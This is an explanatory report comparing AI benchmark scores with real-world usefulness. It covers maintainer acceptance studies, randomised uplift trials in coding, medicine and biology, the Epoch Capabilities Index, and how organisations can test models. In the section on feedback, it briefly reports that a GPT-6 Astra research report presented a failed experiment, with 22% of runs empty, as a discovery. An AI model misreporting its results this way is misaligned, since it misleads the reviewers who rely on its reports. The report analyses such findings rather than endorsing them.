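| Test | Source of tasks | Judge | Standard | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer study | 95 reported problems in three open-source projects | Four maintainers | Would merge the change as it stands | None | 34% after adjustment, against 58% by automated tests |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Maintainers' own projects | Tests and an LLM judge applying maintainers' criteria | No blocker failed, then credit for quality | None | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
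| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 11 tasks from its own work | Epoch AI, using its rubrics | What it expects of an employee | None | 65% of rubric items (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| GDPval | Professionals' past work in 44 occupations | Experts in the same occupation | At least as good as a professional's version | None | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Human evaluators | At least as good as a professional's version | None | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) |

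These percentages count different things. Suppose a model writes ten lease reviews that must each cover ten points, and each review leaves one out. The model has met 90% of the rubric items. If a law partner won't send out an incomplete review, the acceptance rate is 0%. If lawyers' own reviews of the same leases each left out two points, experts might prefer the model's version every time, for a score of 100%. The average of the three figures is 63%, which doesn't match the model's result on any of the three measures.

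Two tests with the same standard can give very different results. On both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, work passes if it is at least as good as a professional's, but GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The main reason is probably that the tasks differ. Language models are good at the documents and spreadsheets that make up much of GDPval, and much worse at producing a finished animation or an architect's 3D model. The GDPval result is therefore more useful to an accountant, while a film studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index.

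Only METR's study had both people and an automated grader mark the same work, so only it measures how far an automated score overstates human acceptance. The Remote Labor Index has no automated score to compare with its low figure, which may reflect hard projects more than any flaw in automated grading. Subtracting METR's 24 points from other benchmark scores would therefore be a mistake, especially since the gap differed by 25 points between two projects in METR's sample and faulty SWE-bench tasks can push the automated score in either direction.

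### People revise their work too

The studies may make AI look worse than it would in ordinary use, because they compare its first attempts with people's finished work. Contributors to open-source projects usually revise a change after receiving comments, sometimes more than once. The 47 human changes in METR's study had already been through this process, while the agents' changes were first drafts. A freelancer's deliverable may likewise be the version that the client approved after two rounds of comments.

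METR accepts the point, so it warns against using its data to compare AI with people. The data include no human first drafts, and plenty of those might fail too. Many of the faults also look easy to correct. If a maintainer tells an agent to follow the project's naming rules, or puts the rules in a file the agent reads every time, that one instruction may prevent dozens of later rejections.

But every round of feedback takes the reviewer's time. Suppose a maintainer could write a fix in 60 minutes, and reading an agent's version and commenting on it takes 15. If the agent succeeds on the second version, the maintainer has spent 30 minutes and saved 30. If it takes five versions, the maintainer has spent 75 minutes and would have been better off writing the fix. An acceptance rate for first drafts can't show which outcome is more common. METR suggests a study that would show this by measuring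 how long agents and people each take to reach a change that the maintainer accepts.

Asking for corrections also works better for some faults than for others. A reviewer can easily see that a chart is cluttered and ask for a simpler one. GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment is harder to correct because the report presented the mistake as a discovery. Before asking for a correction, the reviewer would have had to notice that 22% of the runs had returned no answer and work out why.

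## Do people do better with a model's help?

A model that does good work unaided can still fail to help the person using it. In the lease example, checking used up most of the time the model could have saved. The user may also leave out a fact the model needs, ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) cites a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

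### How an uplift trial works

Comparing people who choose to use a model with people who don't can mislead, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that social scientists who had adopted coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. The agents may have helped, or the most motivated researchers may have been the first to try them. An uplift trial deals with this problem by assigning the model at random.

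Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a model speeds up its lease reviews. It could run a trial in four steps:

1. The lawyers list 40 leases they need to review and estimate how long each would take by hand.
2. A coin toss for each lease decides whether the lawyer may use the model.
3. The lawyers review every lease to their usual standard and record the time, including any spent on prompting and checking.
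4. The firm calculates

change in time = (average time with the model / average time without it) − 1.

If people take an average of 45 minutes with the model and 60 without it, the change in time is −25%. The same result can also be described as working 1.33 times as fast (60/45). The two forms are easy to confuse. For example, working 1.8 times as fast means taking about 44% less time, not 80% less.

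The lawyers have to list the leases before the coin toss, because otherwise they could save the easy ones for the model. A fixed list also means that using the model can't change what the trial counts. Some studies of programmers count lines of code or submitted changes, but a programmer using AI may write longer code or split one change into three without getting more done.

One side can still get the harder leases by chance, especially in a small trial. The firm can correct for that with the estimates from the first step.

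The firm could instead randomly assign each lawyer to use the model for all of their work or none of it. This would also show whether the model changes which work people take on, but it needs more participants because some lawyers are faster than others. In either design, people know whether they have the model, so their hopes for it may affect how hard they work.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

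Trials before 2025 had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, by 56% in one case and 21% in another. But researchers had made up the tasks for these trials, and the 56% came from one in which programmers wrote a very simple web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported METR's attempt to measure the effect on real work.

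METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent revising their code after another developer reviewed it.

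Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The average time was 34% longer before adjustment, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and METR adjusted for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest but misjudged how AI would affect their total time, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

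Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, the models were unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. On AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and only about 4% waiting for it. The trial was too small to show how much each cause contributed.

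One participant, Domenic Denicola, maintains jsdom, a project of more than a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. His account explains how slow work can feel fast. He found that getting an agent to write dozens of similar tests was like a game, and more fun than typing them out. But the agent ignored the style of neighbouring files, got stuck on trivial errors, and needed restarting when a long session went wrong. On the tasks without AI, he sat down and coded. He also wondered whether chance was to blame, because one AI task took over four hours instead of the estimated 30 minutes. But he pointed out that there were bad estimates in both directions and in both groups, which is why a trial needs many tasks.

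The result applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. METR warned against extending it to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved a lot of time.

### The repeat that developers didn't want to join

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

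| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

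For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI. One developer never completed any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates.

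*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tries to estimate how much larger the gain would be with the missing work included. AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most gained about 25%. If half of all relevant work was missing from the trial, and it resembled the most favourable work that remained, the overall gain would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean towards a large effect and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. But the gain could also be above 20%, because the tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without suggest that some of the missing work was far more favourable than anything in the data.

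### One fixed task and two models

METR's next design did not require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, all participants had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time.

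People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. There was only one task, so nobody could hold back a favourable one.

Because of this design, the result covers only one kind of work. A script's running time is easy to measure after every change, so an agent can try many ideas and keep whatever helps, which isn't possible with most office work. The 1.8 figure also compares two models, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to upgrade. A manager choosing between Fable 5 and no model would need a different trial. For the same reason, the figure can't be compared with the 19% slowdown from 2025, which came from comparing AI with no AI.

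### Faster work and more valuable work

All of these trials measured time, but AI also changes what people choose to do. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. Suppose a programmer has never built a certain chart because it would take five hours by hand. With AI she builds it in half an hour, ten times as fast. If the chart is worth as much to her as one hour of her usual work, she has gained the value of half an hour's work, even though AI cut the time for the chart by four and a half hours.

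In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. The 349 technical workers who answered reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR doubts that the true figure is so high. The first trial supports that doubt, because its developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%.

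### Members of the public seeking medical advice

The Oxford trial led by Bean tested people who, unlike experienced programmers, often can't recognise a bad answer. Its 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each read up to two of ten medical scenarios that doctors had written. One scenario was about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind.

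The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
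| The model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's side of a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

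The table shows two separate losses. First, people often left important symptoms out of what they told the model. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that did this, and the person mentioned more later in only seven of those. Second, many people didn't include a relevant condition in their answer even after the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

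The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the people, and their results varied less, so simulations can't replace human participants in testing.

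GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024. A newer model may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would address the first loss, and at giving one clear recommendation, which would address the second. Participants were also role-playing, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. The trial is strong evidence that these models' medical knowledge didn't reach their users, but it can't show how a 2026 model would do.

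### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics around Nairobi, gave a model to clinicians instead of patients. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes a clinician types during a visit and alerts the clinician only when it detects a possible error. Clinicians don't have to decide what to ask the model or remember to ask, which removes one of the problems in the Oxford trial.

The first results, from July 2025, covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Devex reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, ran the study with Penda.

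A randomised trial followed, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2026. The trial included more than 9,600 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions and notes, but didn't significantly change how patients fared in the short term. Treatment failure, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD.

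That is weaker evidence against a benefit than it may seem. Few patients in either group had a treatment fail, so even in a trial this large, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, assuming groups of equal size. The tool's effect could be anything from a one-fifth reduction in failures to a two-fifths increase. The real margin is wider, because patients who saw the same clinician are not independent cases.

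Short-term failure rates may also not reflect the visits where the tool matters most. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer who heard an unusual whoosh in an infant's heartbeat. She credits AI Consult with keeping her from sending the child home, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show what would have happened without the tool, but catching a few such defects could matter a great deal to those children while barely changing an average across thousands of visits for coughs and fevers. The trial used GPT-4o, so its results, like Oxford's, are for an old model.

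### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers measure uplift in biology partly because they fear that a model that teaches beginners laboratory skills could help not only students but also someone who wants to make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours' training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

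Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results were more favourable to the models. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner, and was more likely to reach each of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked except one. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with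 a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models lower the chance of success, to 2.62.

The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They were worse at assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner had no way to tell they were wrong. People who used the models more didn't do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

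Unlike METR's programmers, the participants who had models came to think the models helped less as they gained experience with them between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, participants without models became more convinced that a model would help them.

### Customer support and social science

The best-known positive result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced a tool based on an early GPT model. The tool followed each chat and suggested replies. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality. The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times instead of assigning it at random,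 so the evidence is somewhat weaker than a randomised trial's, but it covers thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs.

Becker and colleagues note that several other studies also found larger gains for less experienced workers. This fits METR's result for experts, but the Oxford and laboratory trials show that inexperience alone doesn't guarantee a gain. A new support agent receives a suggested reply to the message on the screen and can send or edit it in seconds, but a beginner in a laboratory has to know what to ask and may not discover for days that the answer was wrong.

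Anthropic ran the largest recent trial of a coding agent. In March 2026, it gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. None had previously adopted a coding agent. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but didn't submit or post more papers.

Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, so the 14% could be an early sign of either more research or more abandoned drafts. The trial also measured the effect of offering researchers the agent. This is smaller than the effect of using it if many people ignore the offer or the control group finds AI elsewhere, and both seem to have happened. For example, 42% of the researchers with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Anthropic had an interest in a good result because it was testing its own product, but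 the result on papers was unfavorable.

### What people can do afterwards without the model

Using a model can improve people's work but leave them less able to do that kind of work on their own later. To detect this, researchers have to test people again without the model.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who practised without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Another group practised with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They scored 127% higher on the practice problems than the students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

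Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a later quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score higher than those who only had it write the code.

In the customer-support study, by contrast, agents who had been using the tool still worked faster when it broke down than they had before its introduction, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. They had read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, whereas many of the students had just asked for the answer.

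## Does a higher benchmark score predict a more useful model?

The maintainer study shows that a model that scores 92% on a benchmark doesn't necessarily succeed on about 92% of real jobs. A more modest conclusion is that the model will be more useful than one that scored 85%. This could be true even if both scores are far too high, because inflating them by the same amount doesn't change which is higher.

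A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict results outside the test. Universities can check this for an entrance exam by comparing students' scores with their later grades. The equivalent for a language model benchmark is to compare models' scores with how much each model helped its users.

### Why rankings may hold up when scores don't

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but repairable. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks mainly produce a ranking of models. A score depends on how the designers collected and labelled the test items, but these choices tend to affect all models in much the same way.

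In the ImageNet benchmark, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. After a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012, researchers competed on the same test images for years, so their programs might have become good at only those images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that scored higher on the original images generally still scored higher on the new ones.

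The new images were of the same kind as the old ones, but a buyer wants to know how a model will do on different tasks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, 2019) retrained 16 networks on each of 12 other image collections. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated strongly with accuracy on the new tasks (r = 0.96).

These networks had learned from the same ImageNet training images, though, while each language model developer chooses its own training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe the resulting problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Suppose two models are equally good at law, and the developer of one adds thousands of multiple-choice law questions to its training data. This isn't contamination, because none of the questions come from the benchmark used to compare the models. But that model will probably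 still score higher on a multiple-choice law benchmark, without being any better at reviewing a lease.

One proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice questions before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, and the rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more closely than they had without the extra training. But the new rankings show how models perform after that training, while a customer such as a law firm uses a model as it comes. Outsiders also usually can't retrain the leading models in this way.

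### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor basis for ranking models over several years, because the early models fail nearly everything on a hard test and the later ones all do well on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, which Epoch AI explains was developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. In its simplest form,

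expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has 150, and α is 0.1 for both. Model X has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, which gives it a capability of 140. Model Y has taken only the hard one and also scored 73%, which gives it 160. If other models have taken both and scored lower on the hard one, the program can estimate the difference in difficulty from their results, so nobody needs to decide in advance which benchmark is harder.

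The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced better-founded margins of error for the index, partly so that readers could compare two models directly.

An overall score can still hide a difference that matters to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. Which of these two models ranks first overall also depends on the index. Another composite, the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), puts Fable 5.1 five points ahead.

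### What agreement between benchmarks shows

Combining so many tests makes sense only if they broadly agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated tests would produce a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The median of many pairs is therefore more reliable than the correlation for any one of these pairs.

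This is good evidence that a model near the top of one benchmark will be near the top of another. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers two explanations. Models may have a general ability, like IQ in people, that improves their results on everything. Or developers may work on each subject separately, for instance by buying training data for law and then for chemistry, and make sure every release improves on all of them.

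The explanations lead to different predictions about work that no benchmark covers. A general ability should help with that work too. If developers improve one subject at a time, a model could score higher on all 41 benchmarks without improving at a job that nobody bought data for. The correlation would be the same in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark data may be only ordinal, meaning that they rank models without measuring how much better one is than another. Even if the ranking is perfect, a firm deciding whether to pay twice as much for the higher-ranked model also needs to know how much better it is.

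### From checkable tasks to judgement

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether the model succeeded, as it often can in code and mathematics. Benchmark designers favour the same kinds of task because they are easy to grade. Scores may therefore rise fastest for the abilities that are easiest to train, while others, such as choosing a good research question, improve more slowly.

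METR tested some of these less checkable abilities for the capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite it uses to measure time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

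METR rated the evaluation designs of models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The newer models also score higher on benchmarks, so benchmark scores ranked the two groups correctly, but a METR researcher who wanted a usable evaluation would still have had to write it.

### OpenAI's results on its own work

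OpenAI has also tested agents on research tasks from its own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Programmers can test much of that inference code automatically, so the results seem to depend on how hard a task is as well as on whether it is checkable or requires judgement.

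Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts a model's benchmark-based capability index into a predicted time horizon and compares it with the horizon the developer found on its internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of that gap probably comes from how the human times were measured. The times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are for skilled people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's times are for employees who know the code, and a skilled newcomer needs five times as long, a 33-fold gap shrinks to less than sevenfold. Impossible tasks also make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If nobody could do 15% of the internal tasks, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam lists this objection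 himself.

METR would still expect some of the gap to be real. It describes its own tasks as "cleaner" than paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In an earlier study of 18 real programming tasks, METR found that agents often wrote working code that was hard to use without changes.

### Is the gap growing?

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from the company's employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding will take much more work. If developers keep improving checkable abilities faster than judgement, each additional benchmark point will predict less improvement in open-ended work than the one before.

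The studies above are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. METR measures performance on checkable tasks in hours but judges evaluation designs against a bar, so nobody can subtract one result from the other to see how the gap has changed. The designs went from "clearly below" the bar to "borderline above" it within a year, which could be slow or fast progress.

There is also evidence that models can apply what they learned in training to unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, where a model has to rebuild a large program from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But a program can check the answers to these tasks too, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how well the gains carry over to work that is harder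 to verify.

The most favourable evidence about research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If so, high-scoring models are already very useful for at least one complicated kind of work.

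Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure progress. That is reasonable for studying the speed of AI development, but it means the assessment can't independently test whether models with higher index scores are more useful.

### Five models in the right order, none good enough

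A law firm tests five models on its own leases. As in the earlier example, a review takes 60 minutes by hand. A model takes one minute, and a person then needs 45 minutes to check its review and another 50 to repair a bad one. If a is the share of reviews that a partner would accept, the average time with a model is 46 + 50(1 − a) minutes, so the model saves time only if a is above 72%.

| Model | Benchmark score | Reviews accepted | Minutes per lease, 45-minute check | Minutes per lease, 10-minute check |
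|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 41% | 75.5 | 40.5 |
| B | 92% | 46% | 73 | 38 |
| C | 88% | 33% | 79.5 | 44.5 |
| D | 81% | 24% | 84 | 49 |
| E | 70% | 12% | 90 | 55 |

The benchmark puts the models in almost the same order as the partner does. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Only A and B have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Yet a lease takes the firm longer with any of the models than by hand, and 13 minutes longer even with B, the best of them. The correlation doesn't show this, because it would be the same if the partner accepted twice as many reviews from every model.

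If each model marked the passages its statements were based on and checking took only ten minutes, all five models would save time, even though their benchmark scores and acceptance rates would not change.

The correlation of 0.9 also depends on including D and E, two weak models that the firm would probably never consider. Among the top three models, the correlation is only 0.5. A benchmark can be very good at separating this year's models from those of three years ago but of little help in choosing between the top two.

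### Why large gains in scores may have small economic effects

Many organisations may be in the law firm's position. Improvements in a model don't help them until using it is better than working without it, and that threshold depends on how much effort they need to check and fix its output.

Another reason is that people still mostly use AI for only part of a task, as Epoch AI found in its polling. Suppose a report takes 100 minutes and a model can help with 40 of them. If it makes that part ten times as fast, the report takes 64 minutes. A new model that is twice as fast again reduces this only to 62 minutes. A model that could also do some of the other 60 minutes of work would save far more time.

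On this view, larger effects depend on models moving from narrow tasks to messier, open-ended jobs. Epoch AI guesses that fast, reliable computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software as a person would, will increase adoption again.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on people and organisations. They argue that the speed at which organisations and institutions can change limits how fast AI affects the economy. The law firm might have to change who signs off reviews, how it bills for them and what its insurer will cover, and a better model doesn't automatically bring about those changes. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on what would happen if models suddenly improved at open-ended work. Epoch AI's account suggests that use would rise fairly soon, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a long delay.

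### What data would measure predictive validity

A direct test needs benchmark scores and users' results for the same models, and hardly any study has both for more than two or three. In METR's trial on a fixed research task, people did better with the newer of two models. The Oxford medical trial compared three models. When given the whole scenario, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often and Command R+ least often, but Command R+ did best in conversations with participants.

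A better study would choose perhaps 20 models, including several with similar scores, and record those scores before collecting any results. Workers in several occupations would list real jobs in advance. The researchers would randomly assign each job to one of the models or to no model, and measure the time until a reviewer accepted the work, without telling the reviewer which model had been used. Comparison with the jobs done without a model would show whether any of the 20 saved time. Comparing the models with one another would show whether higher scores went with larger time savings, and roughly how many more minutes were saved for each additional point on the index.

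Such a study would be expensive. Testing 20 models on 100 jobs each would take 2,000 jobs, plus those done without a model. If the time per job had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the difference between two models would still have a margin of error of about 8 minutes, which is small enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not close rivals. The estimated correlation would also be imprecise with only 20 models, since a measured value of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.9.

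Developers could publish a comparison that takes fewer resources to produce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use agents and also reports OpenAI's own version of the capability index. If OpenAI ran each of its past models on the same set of employees' tasks and published the success rates beside the index, readers could see how well the index predicted success at one employer. The result would probably overstate how well the index predicts success across different developers' models, because models from a single developer are likely to have more similar training data.

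## How can an organisation test a model for its own use?

Most organisations only need to know whether one model would help with one kind of work. This takes a much smaller study than finding out how well scores predict usefulness across 20 models. Standard metrics are rarely enough to show whether the model would help. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), 61% of participants said they often start with automatic metrics when they evaluate prompts, but one complained that these don't "apply to our problem".

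Suppose an insurer is considering an agent that reads the file on a household claim and drafts the decision letter. A claims handler currently does this, which costs about $60 per claim in staff time. The insurer can start with cheap tests on old claims and pay for a live trial only if the agent does well in those tests.

### Name the decision and the users

The insurer first writes down the decision it needs to make, for example whether to give the agent to all its handlers for household claims under $5,000. It also lists who will use the agent, who will receive the letters and which work the agent would replace. This takes a meeting or two.

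Skipping this step can create unnecessary work. A New York health system had AI draft a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received a response. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that overall use of the drafts was only 19.4%, and that the unneeded drafts gave staff more to review. Asking beforehand which messages needed a reply might have prevented this.

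### Build a private test from past cases

Next, the insurer draws past claims at random, because handlers who choose examples themselves will probably pick memorable ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for testing on real past cases. The researchers took conversations from an earlier model's deployment and had a new model write the next reply, which helped them forecast how often the new model would misbehave in use. They studied unwanted behaviour, so their results are only indirect evidence about the quality of ordinary work.

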